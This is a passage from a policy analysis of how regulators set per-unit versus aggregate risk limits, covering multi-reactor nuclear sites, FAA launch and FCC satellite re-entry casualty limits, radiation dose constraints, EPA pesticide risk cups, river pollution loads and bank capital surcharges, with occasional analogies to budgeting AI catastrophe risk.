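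Two meltdowns can also do more than twice the harm of one. Radiation kills quickly only above a certain dose, and one damaged core might leave many people just below it. In one type of accident in the Seabrook study, doubling the release raised the chance of at least one early death about fivefold. A regulator who estimated each reactor's expected early deaths separately and added them would miss this extra harm. The number of delayed cancers only doubled, because the analysts assumed it rises in proportion to the dose.

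### Fukushima and the studies that followed

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut its connection to the grid, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. All three reactors that had been running melted down. The accidents also made each other worse. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to reactor 2, and hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ducts into reactor 4's building and exploded there. The shared site also helped, because workers could use a surviving generator at reactor 6 to cool both reactors 5 and 6.

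Six months later the Commission ordered a study of a whole American site, with two almost identical reactors, their spent-fuel pools and a store of used fuel in dry casks. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) estimates the yearly frequency of core damage at 1.25 in 10,000 for one reactor and 1.3 in 100,000 for both in the same accident, so about a tenth of one reactor's risk comes from accidents that damage both. The single-reactor figure is slightly above the NRC's benchmark, but it describes the plant as of 2012, before the industry added portable emergency pumps and generators and made other improvements. It also covers only accidents that begin while the reactors are running.

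For each accident sequence, Cooper and Kuritzky multiply the frequency of events that strike both reactors by the chance that one melts, and then by the chance that the other melts too. This last factor is *c* + *q* − *cq*, where *c* is the strength of the link between the reactors and *q* is the second reactor's own chance of failing. The method works much like the beta-factor model. Data were scarce, so the team assigned generic values for *c*, usually 0.2 for equipment failures and 1 for large groups of identical parts. For most earthquake damage, the team assumed that both reactors would be damaged alike. It expects these values to overstate the risk somewhat.

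The average of a tenth covers a wide range. After a loss of grid power, about 5% or less of one reactor's core-damage risk comes from accidents that damage both reactors. For the strongest earthquakes, the figure is 100%. The two reactors' risks are therefore fairly independent only in less severe accidents. A regulator who used the average would underestimate how often the largest events damage both reactors.

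In 2019 and 2023, the International Atomic Energy Agency published guidance on calculating risk at sites with several reactors, and American engineering societies are still writing a standard. Shahen Poghosyan, an agency official, told an NRC conference that analysts still think about one reactor at a time, although nearly 80% of the world's nuclear sites have several, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The magazine also reported that one industry database holds only about a hundred relevant incidents. Using so few cases to estimate how five or six components might fail together requires a lot of extrapolation.

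### Many small reactors

Small modular reactors make it more urgent to define a unit, because some designs would run six or twelve reactors from one control room. EPRI (2026) describes such a plant as a group of identical, independent reactors, possibly in a common building, that the same hazard can strike together. Generating today's nuclear electricity from reactors a tenth the size would take about 4,400 of them. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, core damage would occur somewhere every two or three years on average.

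Each accident would probably be smaller, and designers expect new reactors to have core-damage frequencies at least ten times below those of current ones. In 1990 the Commission welcomed the industry's own target of 1 in 100,000 for new designs but refused to require it. According to an NRC rulemaking paper, the Commission later reaffirmed that the existing safety goals and working limits were sufficient for new plants. If regulators allow more reactors under the old limit, the safety of the whole fleet depends on companies voluntarily doing better than the limit requires.

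The NRC has moved some way towards judging several modules together. The guidance it endorsed in 2020 compares the total risk from all the accidents considered in a design with the health objectives per plant-year, and a plant under that guidance may have several modules. In December 2024, however, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, the advocacy group that published *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), was still trying to build agreement on how to measure total risk under Part 53, the NRC's proposed licensing rule for new reactors.

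A threshold that applies to each reactor may not reflect a plant's total output. NRC staff noticed in 2011 that insurance rules were stricter for reactors producing at least 100 megawatts each. A plant could stay below that threshold by using smaller modules, even if together they produced far more.

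## Rocket launches and satellite re-entry: a limit per flight with no limit on flights

When the FAA licenses a commercial rocket launch, it limits the danger to people on the ground. It measures that danger in expected casualties, the average number of members of the public whom the flight would kill or seriously injure. Until 2016, a single-use rocket had to meet a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic releases, and the distant effects of a blast, such as flying glass. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three together.

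### Why the agency merged the limits

The three limits came out of an earlier dispute over a total, which the FAA recounted in the Federal Register (2014) when it proposed merging them. In 1999 it had borrowed the Air Force's limit of 30 in a million and applied it only to debris. It then proposed 30 in a million for all three hazards combined, and companies objected that this was too strict. The FAA thought a higher combined limit would be ideal in principle, but it had no data to justify one. In 2006 it instead gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million. That allowed a total of 90 in a million, three times what the FAA had proposed, without the agency having to defend that total.

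Separate limits also produced odd decisions. A rocket with a risk of 30 in a million from each of the three hazards, or 90 in total, could fly, while one with 31 from debris and none from the other two could not, although its total risk was about a third as large. The FAA argued that what matters is how many people a launch might hurt, regardless of the hazard.

By 2010 the Air Force and NASA had both moved to a combined limit of 100 in a million, the Air Force after more than 5,000 launches under its old limit. Under the FAA's own limits, every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver, partly because of the flight path. For SpaceX's 2012 mission, the estimated debris risk was between 98 and 121 in a million, the toxic risk was below 10 in a million, and the blast risk was practically zero.

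To add up the hazards, the FAA used a medical scale that ranks injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). Any injury at level 3 or above counts as a casualty, whether a fuel tank or a gas cloud causes it.

The assumptions behind the estimates must also be compatible. A cautious analyst of blast risk assumes everyone is indoors near windows, while a cautious analyst of toxic gas assumes at least some of the same people are outdoors. Adding the two results counts some people in both places. The FAA recommended realistic assumptions, and noted that the error is usually small because one hazard tends to account for most of the risk.

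### What operators gained and what the public lost

Operators can now offset a high risk from one hazard with a low risk from another. Debris can account for nearly all the risk allowed for a rocket like SpaceX's in 2012. The FAA expected the change to make 38 waivers unnecessary over ten years, saving companies and the agency between $8.3 million and $16.7 million.

The public lost the separate cap on each hazard, so the permitted debris risk more than tripled. It also lost the extra scrutiny of the waiver process, in which the FAA examined the details of a particular rocket and mission before letting a launch exceed the limit.

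The permitted total also rose, by more than the change from 90 to 100 in a million suggests. The FAA states the new limit to one significant digit, so any estimate up to 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risk, objected that this set the limit about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates are too rough for the difference to be meaningful. For example, the Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet accepted methods put its chance of failure on one later mission at between under 2% and over 4%.

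That uncertainty is real, but it doesn't justify rounding in the operator's favour. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which would have ruled out any risk above 95 in a million. The FAA rejected this as implying too much precision, although 9 in 100,000 also has only one significant digit. Rounding hardly matters for a single launch, but if every launch used the extra room, the total permitted risk would be 50% higher.

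The rule also set separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for launch and re-entry. Previously, a spacecraft designed to return had to keep its debris risk for the whole mission within 30 in a million, because the FAA did not want separate limits for launch and re-entry to add up to 60. The FAA now reasoned that launch and re-entry are separate decisions, because an operator checks the spacecraft in orbit before deciding to bring it down. ACTA asked what happens if the spacecraft fails that check and eventually falls to Earth by itself. The FAA answered that it can legally license only deliberate re-entries, so this risk counts towards neither limit.

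The rules still protect each person living near a launch site, because a single-use rocket may not expose anyone to a risk of more than 1 in a million from any one hazard.

The safety record supports the new limit less than it seems to. In its proposal, the FAA said that government launches had supplied the historical data it needed to raise the limit. In the final rule, it denied relying on past successes and stressed that the law allows it to regulate only as far as necessary, and that the Air Force and NASA had settled on the same figure. The final rule's reasoning is safer. Even if all 5,000 Air Force launches had carried a risk of 100 in a million, the expected total would have been half a casualty. A record without casualties is therefore likely under either limit and can't show which one is right.

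### More launches at the same limit

The risk limit applies to each launch separately. Since March 2026, all licensing has come under one set of rules, Part 450, which the FAA (2026) says allows one licence to cover a portfolio of operations, vehicles and launch sites. But the FAA told Congress in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023) that each launch under such a licence must meet the same safety criteria, and that "the number of launches does not matter".

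The yearly total therefore depends on traffic. The FAA (2024) counted 148 licensed launches and re-entries in fiscal 2024. dpa-AFX's *FAA Announces Major Move To Streamline Commercial Space Licensing* (2026) gives a record 204 for fiscal 2025 and a forecast of 507 for 2036. According to Space Daily's *The United States recorded 178 rocket launches in 2025* (2026), a new national space policy sets a goal for American launch ranges to be able to support more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, including flights the FAA does not license. The table assumes that every flight is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000.

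| Year | Launches and re-entries | Expected casualties a year | One casualty every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 148 | 0.015 | 68 years |
| Fiscal 2025 | 204 | 0.020 | 49 years |
| 2036 (forecast) | 507 | 0.051 | 20 years |
| 2030 (policy target) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 years |

If every flight in fiscal 2025 had instead been at 149 in a million, the interval would be 33 years. The total risk is lower when actual flights are below the limit. Growth in launches is also not guaranteed. SatNews' *FAA Licensed Launches Decline in FY2026* (2026) reported that licensed launches fell in the latest fiscal year.

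These risks are small compared with most industrial risks. The FAA says that more than 1,170 licensed or permitted operations have caused no public deaths or injuries. At today's limit, that many flights would be expected to cause about 0.12 casualties, so a record of no casualties would be likely even if every flight had carried the maximum allowed risk.

When the FAA adopted the limit, it promised to review it periodically and to consider the number of launches and re-entries, among other factors. Keeping the permitted yearly total at its 2025 level until 2036 would require cutting the limit per flight from 100 in a million to about 40 in a million. In licensing, only the environmental review considers launches together, by looking at their cumulative effects. In 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would let it waive environmental requirements it considers unnecessary, though dpa-AFX reports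 that requirements needed for public safety would stay.

### Ten thousand satellites

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio and telecommunications regulator, licenses commercial satellites and therefore also regulates how they come down at the end of their lives. It limits each spacecraft to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty on the ground, the same figure the government adopted as a guideline in 2001. A re-entering object reaches that risk if the surviving debris could hit people over a combined area of about seven square metres.

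This works well enough for a few large objects a year. But suppose a company runs a constellation (a group of satellites that provide one service together) of 10,000 and replaces each satellite every five years, which means 2,000 re-entries a year. If each satellite only just met the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 2,000 × 0.0001 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The limit also gives operators a reason to divide a service among more spacecraft, since replacing one large satellite with ten small ones gives them ten allowances.

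The FAA's 2023 report examined this problem at Congress's request. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, did the calculations. It assumed that the 12 large constellations proposed to the FCC by March 2021 would all be complete in 2035, with 54,902 satellites in orbit and 9,800 re-entering each year. Each year, those re-entries would drop 28,000 hazardous fragments and cause an expected 0.6 casualties, compared with about 0.07 from all re-entering space objects in 2021. More than 85% of the risk would come from SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites.

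This could happen without any satellite breaking the rules. Dividing 0.6 by 9,800 gives an average risk of about 1 in 16,000 per satellite, which is within the FCC's limit.

In one passage, the FAA wrongly treats the expected 0.61 casualties as a 61% chance that someone dies. Casualties include serious injuries, and if the accidents are independent and each hurts one person, the chance of at least one casualty is about 46%.

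The FCC's limit also does not count people in aircraft. Aerospace estimated a 0.0007 chance that falling debris would bring down an airliner in 2035. With an average of 120 people on board, that adds about 0.08 expected casualties, roughly a seventh of the figure for the ground. This is a small addition under a limit on expected casualties, but an F-N limit could give it much more weight.

Whether any of this is a problem depends on how risk is measured. The FAA argued that when casualties are so rare, individual risk is a better guide than collective risk. Spread over about eight billion people, 0.6 casualties a year gives each person a risk of 1 in 13 billion. The FAA quotes this figure for 2021, but it matches the 2035 total. That risk is less than one ten-thousandth of the level that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable, but a cap on individual risk hardly limits total casualties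 when the danger is spread over the whole planet.

### SpaceX's objections

SpaceX rejected the findings in a letter dated 9 October 2023, calling the claims about Starlink "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to KTVZ. Geo News (2023) reported that SpaceX said its satellites burn up completely on re-entry and that Aerospace had not considered SpaceX's own analysis. The company also objected that the debris estimates came from a 23-year-old study of satellites made of different materials.

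The dispute was about how much of each satellite reaches the ground. SpaceX had used a standard NASA program to calculate that nothing hazardous survives re-entry, and the FCC had accepted this. Aerospace estimated that each satellite could leave three fragments of about 300 grams, and the FAA adopted this as the more conservative assumption. The FAA conceded that the increase in risk would be minimal if SpaceX was right, and suggested determining definitively whether it was. Without Starlink, the 2035 estimate would fall below 0.1 casualties a year, not far above the 2021 level.

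The lack of injuries up to then could not settle the question. SpaceNews cited the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell's count of 358 Starlink satellites that had already come down. On Aerospace's assumptions, the expected number of people hurt by those re-entries was only about 0.02, so there would probably have been no casualties whoever was right. Recovering fragments, or showing in tests that none survive, would be much better evidence.

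A wrong estimate of this kind would make little difference for a single satellite. But Starlink accounts for more than 8,000 of the 9,800 yearly re-entries in Aerospace's scenario, and an error in the analysis of one design recurs in every copy. The FCC's per-satellite test allows the same margin of error whether a design will re-enter once or thousands of times.

### A limit for the whole constellation

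In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on whether to limit the combined casualty risk of a constellation. Companies that ran or might run large constellations mostly preferred a limit for each satellite, while others mostly preferred a combined one. The FCC still had no combined limit when the FAA reported to Congress in 2023.

The FAA listed some practical difficulties with a yearly risk budget. Regulators could give out shares first come, first served, which favours established companies. They could split the budget equally among each year's applicants, but then everyone would have to apply at the start of the year. They could also use a rolling average. They would also have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launches or the year it comes down, which may be hard to predict. Most of these questions would also arise if a regulator divided an AI risk budget among developers,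 some of whom had not yet entered the market.

Other guidance supports a combined measure but gives no number for it. The American government's standard practices for its own space programmes, revised in 2019, define a large constellation as one with at least 100 satellites and say that programmes should limit its cumulative casualty risk. Aerospace pointed out that the practices don't specify how to measure that risk, such as whether to include spare satellites, or whether to count risk per year or over the constellation's whole life. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends that designers keep each spacecraft's risk below 1 in 10,000 and also evaluate the yearly risk of the whole system.

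A strict combined limit would change how companies design satellites. Suppose the total risk from the constellation of 10,000 satellites had to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. With 2,000 re-entries a year, each satellite's share would be 1 in 20 million. Analysts usually count at least 0.36 square metres of dangerous area for each hazardous fragment, to allow for the space a person takes up. Since seven square metres corresponds to a risk of 1 in 10,000, one fragment carries a risk of about 1 in 190,000, roughly a hundred times the satellite's share. The operator could therefore allow only about one hazardous fragment per hundred satellites. It would have to build satellites that burn up almost entirely, or steer them into remote parts of the ocean, which the FAA calls the most effective way to reduce the risk.

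The division of responsibility between the agencies made a combined limit less likely. The FAA said it could add one to its review of what rockets carry, but that this would need a new rule, which it would not pursue if the FCC began regulating the combined risk. The FAA did propose limits on letting the upper stages of rockets fall uncontrolled, but these do not cover satellites.

Even a combined limit from the FAA would have gaps, because the agency has no authority over foreign companies' launches from abroad. If an operator launched 50 satellites on American rockets and 50 on foreign ones, the FAA could not count all 100 towards the limit. The FCC covers more satellites, since it licenses American ones wherever they launch and reviews the debris plans of foreign communications satellites whose operators want access to the American market.

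## Radiation, pesticides and river pollution: one limit shared by many sources

American regulators cap the casualty risk of each satellite but not of a whole constellation. Regulators of radiation, pesticide residues and river pollution first decide how much of the hazard a person or a river can take from all sources together, and then how much of that each source may add.

### A limit for each person and a lower one for each source

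Most countries base their radiation rules on advice from an independent charity, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Its 2007 recommendations, Publication 103, advise that no member of the public should receive more than 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from all regulated sources together. Natural radiation and medical treatment don't count towards this limit. The millisievert accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches, so a regulator can add a dose from contaminated fish to one from standing near a waste store.

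A company controls its own discharges but not those of its neighbours, so it can't tell whether the people nearby are within the limit of 1 mSv a year. ICRP therefore recommends a lower figure for each source, called a dose constraint. For waste disposal, the constraint is no more than about 0.3 mSv a year. Someone exposed to three sources at that level would receive 0.9 mSv a year, but a fourth would raise the total to 1.2 mSv, which is over the limit.

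Unlike the Dutch formula for chemical plants, the dose constraint has no term for the number of sources. ICRP assumes that one source will usually dominate any person's exposure, and acknowledges that regulators can rarely assess a person's total dose. National regulators set the constraints for the public and can make them stricter. Britain's former Health Protection Agency (HPA) advised 0.15 mSv for a new waste facility, which would leave room for six such sources within the public dose limit.

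ICRP also meant constraints to protect individuals, a purpose that has little to do with sharing a total. Operators are supposed to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, weighing the cost of protection against the benefit to everyone exposed. That calculation can lead to a plan that protects most people well and a few people badly, and a constraint limits the dose to those few. In an undated memorandum on its policy, ICRP admitted that it had not explained the idea clearly and that few regulators had put it into practice.

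An operator could still get a larger allowance by counting one source as two, much as a Dutch plant owner could split a plant between two companies. ICRP warns against subdividing sources artificially, but it relies on the regulator and the operator to agree on a definition of a source that fits the spirit of the policy.

These limits and constraints apply to doses that regulators expect people to receive. For accidents, ICRP recommends a risk constraint, under which no source may expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 100,000. This is about as strict as the dose constraint. ICRP equates 5 mSv a year with a 2 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer, and at that rate 0.3 mSv corresponds to 1.2 in 100,000. But ICRP recommends a limit only on a person's total dose, not on their total accident risk. Rare accidents, which are a closer parallel to an AI catastrophe, are therefore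 limited only source by source.

### Who adds up the doses

Britain's environment and food agencies check the total dose. They survey what people near nuclear sites eat and where they spend their time, test the food, and measure radiation on the shore. They estimate the total dose for several typical ways of living and compare the highest with the limit of 1 mSv. According to *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* (2025), this took around 10,000 analyses and measurements in 2024. The highest dose was 0.22 mSv at Capenhurst in north-west England, followed by 0.20 mSv on the Cumbrian coast near the Sellafield nuclear site.

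The most exposed person in Cumbria ate a lot of crab, lobster and other seafood. Sellafield and a nearby waste repository contributed only 0.018 mSv to that person's dose. The other 0.18 mSv came from a former phosphate plant at Whitehaven, whose past discharges still contaminate the seafood. This fits ICRP's presumption that one source dominates. But a regulator who added up only the nuclear sites' permitted discharges would have missed nine tenths of the dose, and tightening those sites' permits would not have reduced that part.

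The doses are well below the limit partly because operators have had to reduce them further where reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop this requirement, known as ALARA, from American rules and replace it with a list of actions that depend on how large the doses might be. WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the limit of 1 mSv for the public would stay. The industry's trade association said companies would not let doses rise to the limits, and work is indeed slower and more expensive where there is more radiation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in certain cases, though still below the cap. If more sources used their full allowance, regulators would have to check the total much more carefully.

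### The pesticide risk cup

America's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to review pesticides mostly one at a time, and often looked only at one route of exposure, such as food. In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress dropped a zero-risk standard for cancer-causing food additives and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from aggregate exposure" (Weinstein, Holmstead and colleagues, 1998, *The Food Quality Protection Act*). Aggregate exposure covers food, drinking water and use around the home. The act also requires the EPA to consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way.

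The EPA calls the total pesticide exposure it permits a "risk cup". NASD's *Organophosphates and the Risk Cup* explains that the agency attributed about 80% of a typical American's pesticide intake to food and the rest to water and household use. If total exposure exceeds the limit, the EPA must reduce tolerances, the maximum residues legally allowed on food.

Pesticides differ in strength, so the EPA converts each one into an equivalent dose of a reference chemical before adding the doses together. In the made-up example below, the shared limit is 100 micrograms of the reference chemical a day.

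| Pesticide | Daily intake (micrograms) | Strength relative to reference | Amount in the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| C | 150 | 0.1 | 15 |
| D (newcomer) | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |

The three existing pesticides fill 95 units of the cup, so adding D would bring the total to 105. The EPA could refuse D, or it could make room for all of D by cutting the intake of B by half a microgram.

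The size of the cup already allows for uncertainty. Toxicologists estimate a dose that causes little or no harm in studies, usually of animals, and divide it by safety factors. The 1996 act requires another factor of ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a smaller factor is safe.

### Which uses had to go

The EPA began with the organophosphates, insecticides that disable an enzyme the nervous system needs. According to its *Organophosphorus Cumulative Risk Assessment* (2006), the agency assessed them individually, reducing exposure where necessary, and also assessed the group as a whole. It chose which uses to end without a formula, by looking for those that exposed people most, especially children, and negotiating with the manufacturers. In 1999 the makers of methyl parathion gave up its use on many fruits and vegetables. In 2000 the makers of chlorpyrifos agreed to end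 nearly all household uses and its use on tomatoes, but kept most farm uses. By 2006 the EPA had concluded that the remaining organophosphate uses together met the standard.

A limit on total exposure to a pesticide doesn't determine which uses must end, because many combinations of uses could fit within it. In 2021, for example, the EPA revoked every food tolerance for chlorpyrifos, on the grounds that all its uses together were unsafe. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 2023 because the EPA had not properly considered keeping eleven crop uses that its own scientists had found might be safe if the others ended. In December 2024 the EPA proposed to keep the tolerances for those eleven uses and revoke the rest.

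Pesticide law is stricter with existing products than the reactor advisers' proposal, which would block new reactors at a site over its limit but leave the old ones alone. Under the 1996 act, the EPA may "establish or leave in effect" a tolerance only if it is safe, so old and new uses face the same test. If existing uses already take up the whole limit, a company can make room for a new product by giving up one of its own uses. Otherwise its rivals must give up some of theirs, either voluntarily or because the EPA makes them. The act reserves nothing for newcomers and doesn't say whose uses should be cut, which probably favours companies whose products are already on sale.

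A newcomer can also avoid a full risk cup by inventing a pesticide that works differently, because each group of similar pesticides has its own cup. EPA's *Assessing Pesticide Cumulative Risk* lists four groups (organophosphates, N-methyl carbamates, triazines and chloroacetanilides), and nobody adds their cups together. The carbamates disable the same enzyme as the organophosphates, but the EPA assessed them separately because their effect wears off much faster.

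### A river's daily load

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 requires factories and sewage plants to have permits for what they discharge. If a river is still too dirty when they comply, the state must calculate its total maximum daily load, the most of a given pollutant that can enter the water each day without breaching the river's quality standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)* describes this part of the law as dormant until lawsuits forced the states and the EPA to act.

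Minnesota Pollution Control Agency's *Overview of TMDLs* gives the formula:

$$\text{TMDL} = \text{WLA} + \text{LA} + \text{MOS} + \text{RC}$$

The wasteload allocation (WLA) is the share for sources with permits, known as point sources, such as sewage plants. The load allocation (LA) is for natural background and sources without permits, mostly diffuse ones such as rain washing fertiliser off fields. The margin of safety (MOS) covers uncertainty in the estimates, and the optional reserve capacity (RC) allows for growth.

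If a river carries a million cubic metres of water a day and its standard for phosphorus is 0.1 grams per cubic metre, it can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state might divide this load as follows.

| Source | Load today (kg a day) | Share (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Two sewage plants | 60 | 30 |
| Farms and other runoff | 90 | 45 |
| Natural background | 10 | 10 |
| Margin of safety | – | 10 |
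| Reserve for growth | – | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 100 |

Sewage plants and farms must each halve their load. The state writes the plants' share into their permits, which must be consistent with the allocation. Werbach (2010) explains in *Third Party TMDLs* that the EPA approves only the loads, not the permit limits, the timetable or the measures farmers should take. The agency can therefore approve a division that nobody has a workable plan to carry out.

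### Room for newcomers

If a new factory wants to discharge 4 kilograms a day, the state can give it most of the reserve. Without a reserve, the two sewage plants would have to cut their share by another 13% to make room. If a second factory then wants 3 kilograms, only 1 is left, so the state must refuse the request or take 2 kilograms from someone else. A reserve therefore postpones the argument about whose limit to cut, but it means stricter limits for everyone already there.

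The margin of safety and the reserve serve different purposes, but states may combine them. *Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety*, a conference paper, quotes the statute's requirement that the margin take into account "any lack of knowledge" and adds that an explicit margin can also include reserve capacity for population growth or climate change. If new factories then use up the combined amount, the river has no protection left against a mistake in the calculation.

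A reserve also leaves no real room for a newcomer if others exceed their shares. If the sewage plants comply and the farms change nothing, the river in the example receives 130 kilograms a day, and the factory's 4 kilograms make it 134. Federal rules partly guard against this by requiring a new discharger on a polluted river to show that enough of the load remains unallocated and that existing dischargers are on a schedule to bring the river up to standard. In 2007 a federal appeals court applied this rule to a copper mine planned beside Pinto Creek in Arizona. The creek already contained too much copper, and the company had offered to offset its discharge by cleaning up part of an abandoned mine upstream. The court rejected the permit anyway because the existing dischargers were not on such schedules. The rule prevents new pollution from being approved on the basis of cuts that may never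 happen, but it can also block a newcomer whose arrival might have left the water cleaner.

### Units, oversight and the power to refuse

A shared limit needs a unit in which regulators can add up the sources. For radiation, they assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Each millisievert then adds the same risk however much a person has already received, so a regulator can judge one source without knowing the others. A 2025 executive order told the NRC to reconsider this model, and the agency kept it as the best available, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). For organophosphate pesticides, regulators expect little harm until the total reaches a certain level. A residue that is harmless alone may therefore be harmful in combination, so regulators can't judge it without knowing the rest.

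Even a good unit covers only one kind of harm. Phosphorus and mercury in the same river have separate daily load limits, and different groups of pesticides have separate risk cups. A yearly chance of catastrophe would cover all three AI risk domains, but officials can't measure it the way they measure radioactivity in a lobster or phosphorus in a river.

The regulator must also be able to track every source. The EPA can do this fairly well for pesticides, because companies need its approval to sell them. Runoff is harder to track, since it comes from thousands of fields and varies with the weather. For diffuse sources like these, the federal regulation on pollution loads, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, accepts anything from "reasonably accurate estimates to gross allotments." The agency can therefore add up a river's shares exactly without knowing whether one of the largest is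 accurate.

But the river programme has failed mainly because regulators lack the power to refuse pollution from farms. Permits bind sewage plants and factories, while the federal programme relies mostly on voluntary incentives for farms. In the example, closing both sewage plants would still leave a load of 100 kilograms, which uses up the whole margin and reserve. The federal rules can make this worse by allowing a state to give point sources a larger share if it expects stronger controls on runoff. If the state assumed that farms would cut their load to 25 kilograms instead of 45, it could let the sewage plants discharge 50 kilograms, and the river would receive 150 if the farms then did nothing.

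*Clean Water Act* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a representative sample of 191 older load limits. State officials responsible for these limits said that 83% had met their targets for point sources, but only 20% had met their targets for diffuse sources. About 50,000 limits had been approved by then, according to LSU Law's *Making the Clean Water Act Work*, which reprints the findings. At past rates of funding and restoration, repairing the damage from diffuse sources would take more than 1,000 years, according to the Water Environment Federation's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014).

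GAO recommended that the EPA issue new regulations on how states write the limits, and asked Congress to consider changing the law's approach to diffuse pollution. The EPA agreed that the limits needed better features but did not commit to new regulations. Better limits would help states plan, but the EPA could not make farmers keep to their share unless Congress gave it that power.

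## Banks: dividing system-wide risk among firms

Two bank failures can do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, unlike phosphorus from two sewage plants, which adds up in a river. A failing bank may default on what it owes other banks and sell assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets that other banks hold. Until the financial crisis of 2007–08, bank supervisors concentrated on keeping each bank sound. Since then, they have required the largest banks to be safer than the rest, and economists have worked out how to divide the risk of a whole banking system among its members.

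### What rules for single banks missed

A bank's capital is the owners' stake in it, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. If every bank meets the same ratio, all are roughly equally likely to fail, but some failures do more harm than others. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it correctly expected no material effect on other banks. In September 2008 the American authorities offered emergency support to the insurer AIG because they feared that its failure would hurt the whole economy. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) uses these two cases to introduce a firm's importance to the system.

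They also describe a danger that supervisors can't see by examining one bank. A bank that spreads its loans across many industries usually becomes safer. But if every bank does this, they all end up with similar loans and are more likely to fail together.

The Federal Reserve's 2015 white paper *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* adds that large firms had too little incentive to guard against their own failure, and that relying on government rescues would weaken that incentive further. In 2010 Congress told the Federal Reserve to set standards that become stricter as a firm's importance to the financial system increases. The Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, introduced a capital surcharge for "global systemically important banks" (GSIBs) and phased it in between 2016 and 2019.

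### Five times the damage, a fifth of the chance

The surcharge follows what regulators call the expected-impact rule. A bank's expected damage is its yearly probability of failure (*P*) times the damage its failure would do to the economy (*D*). For a large bank, this should equal the expected damage from a reference bank, which is an ordinary bank that pays no surcharge:

$$P_{\text{large}} \times D_{\text{large}} = P_{\text{ref}} \times D_{\text{ref}}$$

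Suppose the reference bank has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year and its failure would cost the economy $100 billion. Its expected damage is then $1 billion a year. If a large bank's failure would cost $500 billion, its chance of failing each year must be no more than 1 in 500 to keep its expected damage to the same $1 billion.

To turn that probability into an amount of capital, the Federal Reserve used the returns of the 50 largest American banks from 1987 to 2014. On its fitted curve, a bank has a 1 in 100 chance of losing at least 4.4% of its risk-weighted assets in a year, and a 1 in 500 chance of losing at least 7.9%. The large bank therefore needs about 3.5 percentage points more capital than the reference bank. In general:

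$$\text{surcharge} = 2.18 \times \ln\left(\frac{D_{\text{large}}}{D_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Each doubling of the damage adds about 1.5 points. The reference bank's own probability of failure drops out of the formula, so regulators need only the ratio of the two damages.

This rule is fairer than a single limit for every reactor or rocket launch, because it requires units that could do more harm to be safer. But like those limits, it does not cap the total risk. In this example, eight large banks that exactly meet the rule have a combined expected damage of $8 billion a year, and a ninth would raise it to $9 billion. The rule also does not account for whether the banks would fail in the same year.

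The Basel Committee conceded that the rule assumes policymakers are neutral about risk. A society that is especially averse to very large crises would want a higher surcharge than the rule gives.

### Choosing the ordinary bank

Regulators can't observe the damage a bank's failure would cause before it happens, so they use a score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* (2013) gives equal weight to five categories: size, links with other financial firms, cross-border activity, complexity, and how hard it would be to replace the bank's services. A bank's score in each category is its average share of the total for a worldwide sample of banks, in hundredths of a percent, so a bank with 3% of the total in every category would score 300.

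The American scoring method uses reliance on short-term borrowing from financial markets in place of the category for how easily a bank's services can be replaced. The Federal Reserve assumed that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage, though it thought the damage probably rises faster than the score. The table shows the surcharge that each of the four reference banks it considered would have implied for JPMorgan Chase, the American bank with the highest score.

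| Reference bank | Surcharge, international method | Surcharge, American method |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with $50 billion in assets | 9.6–12.4% | 6.0–7.7% |
| A bank with $250 billion in assets | 5.7–7.4% | 5.1–6.5% |
| The highest-scoring bank outside the GSIB group | 4.2–5.5% | 4.4–5.7% |
| A hypothetical bank exactly on the dividing line | 2.5–3.2% | 4.1–5.3% |

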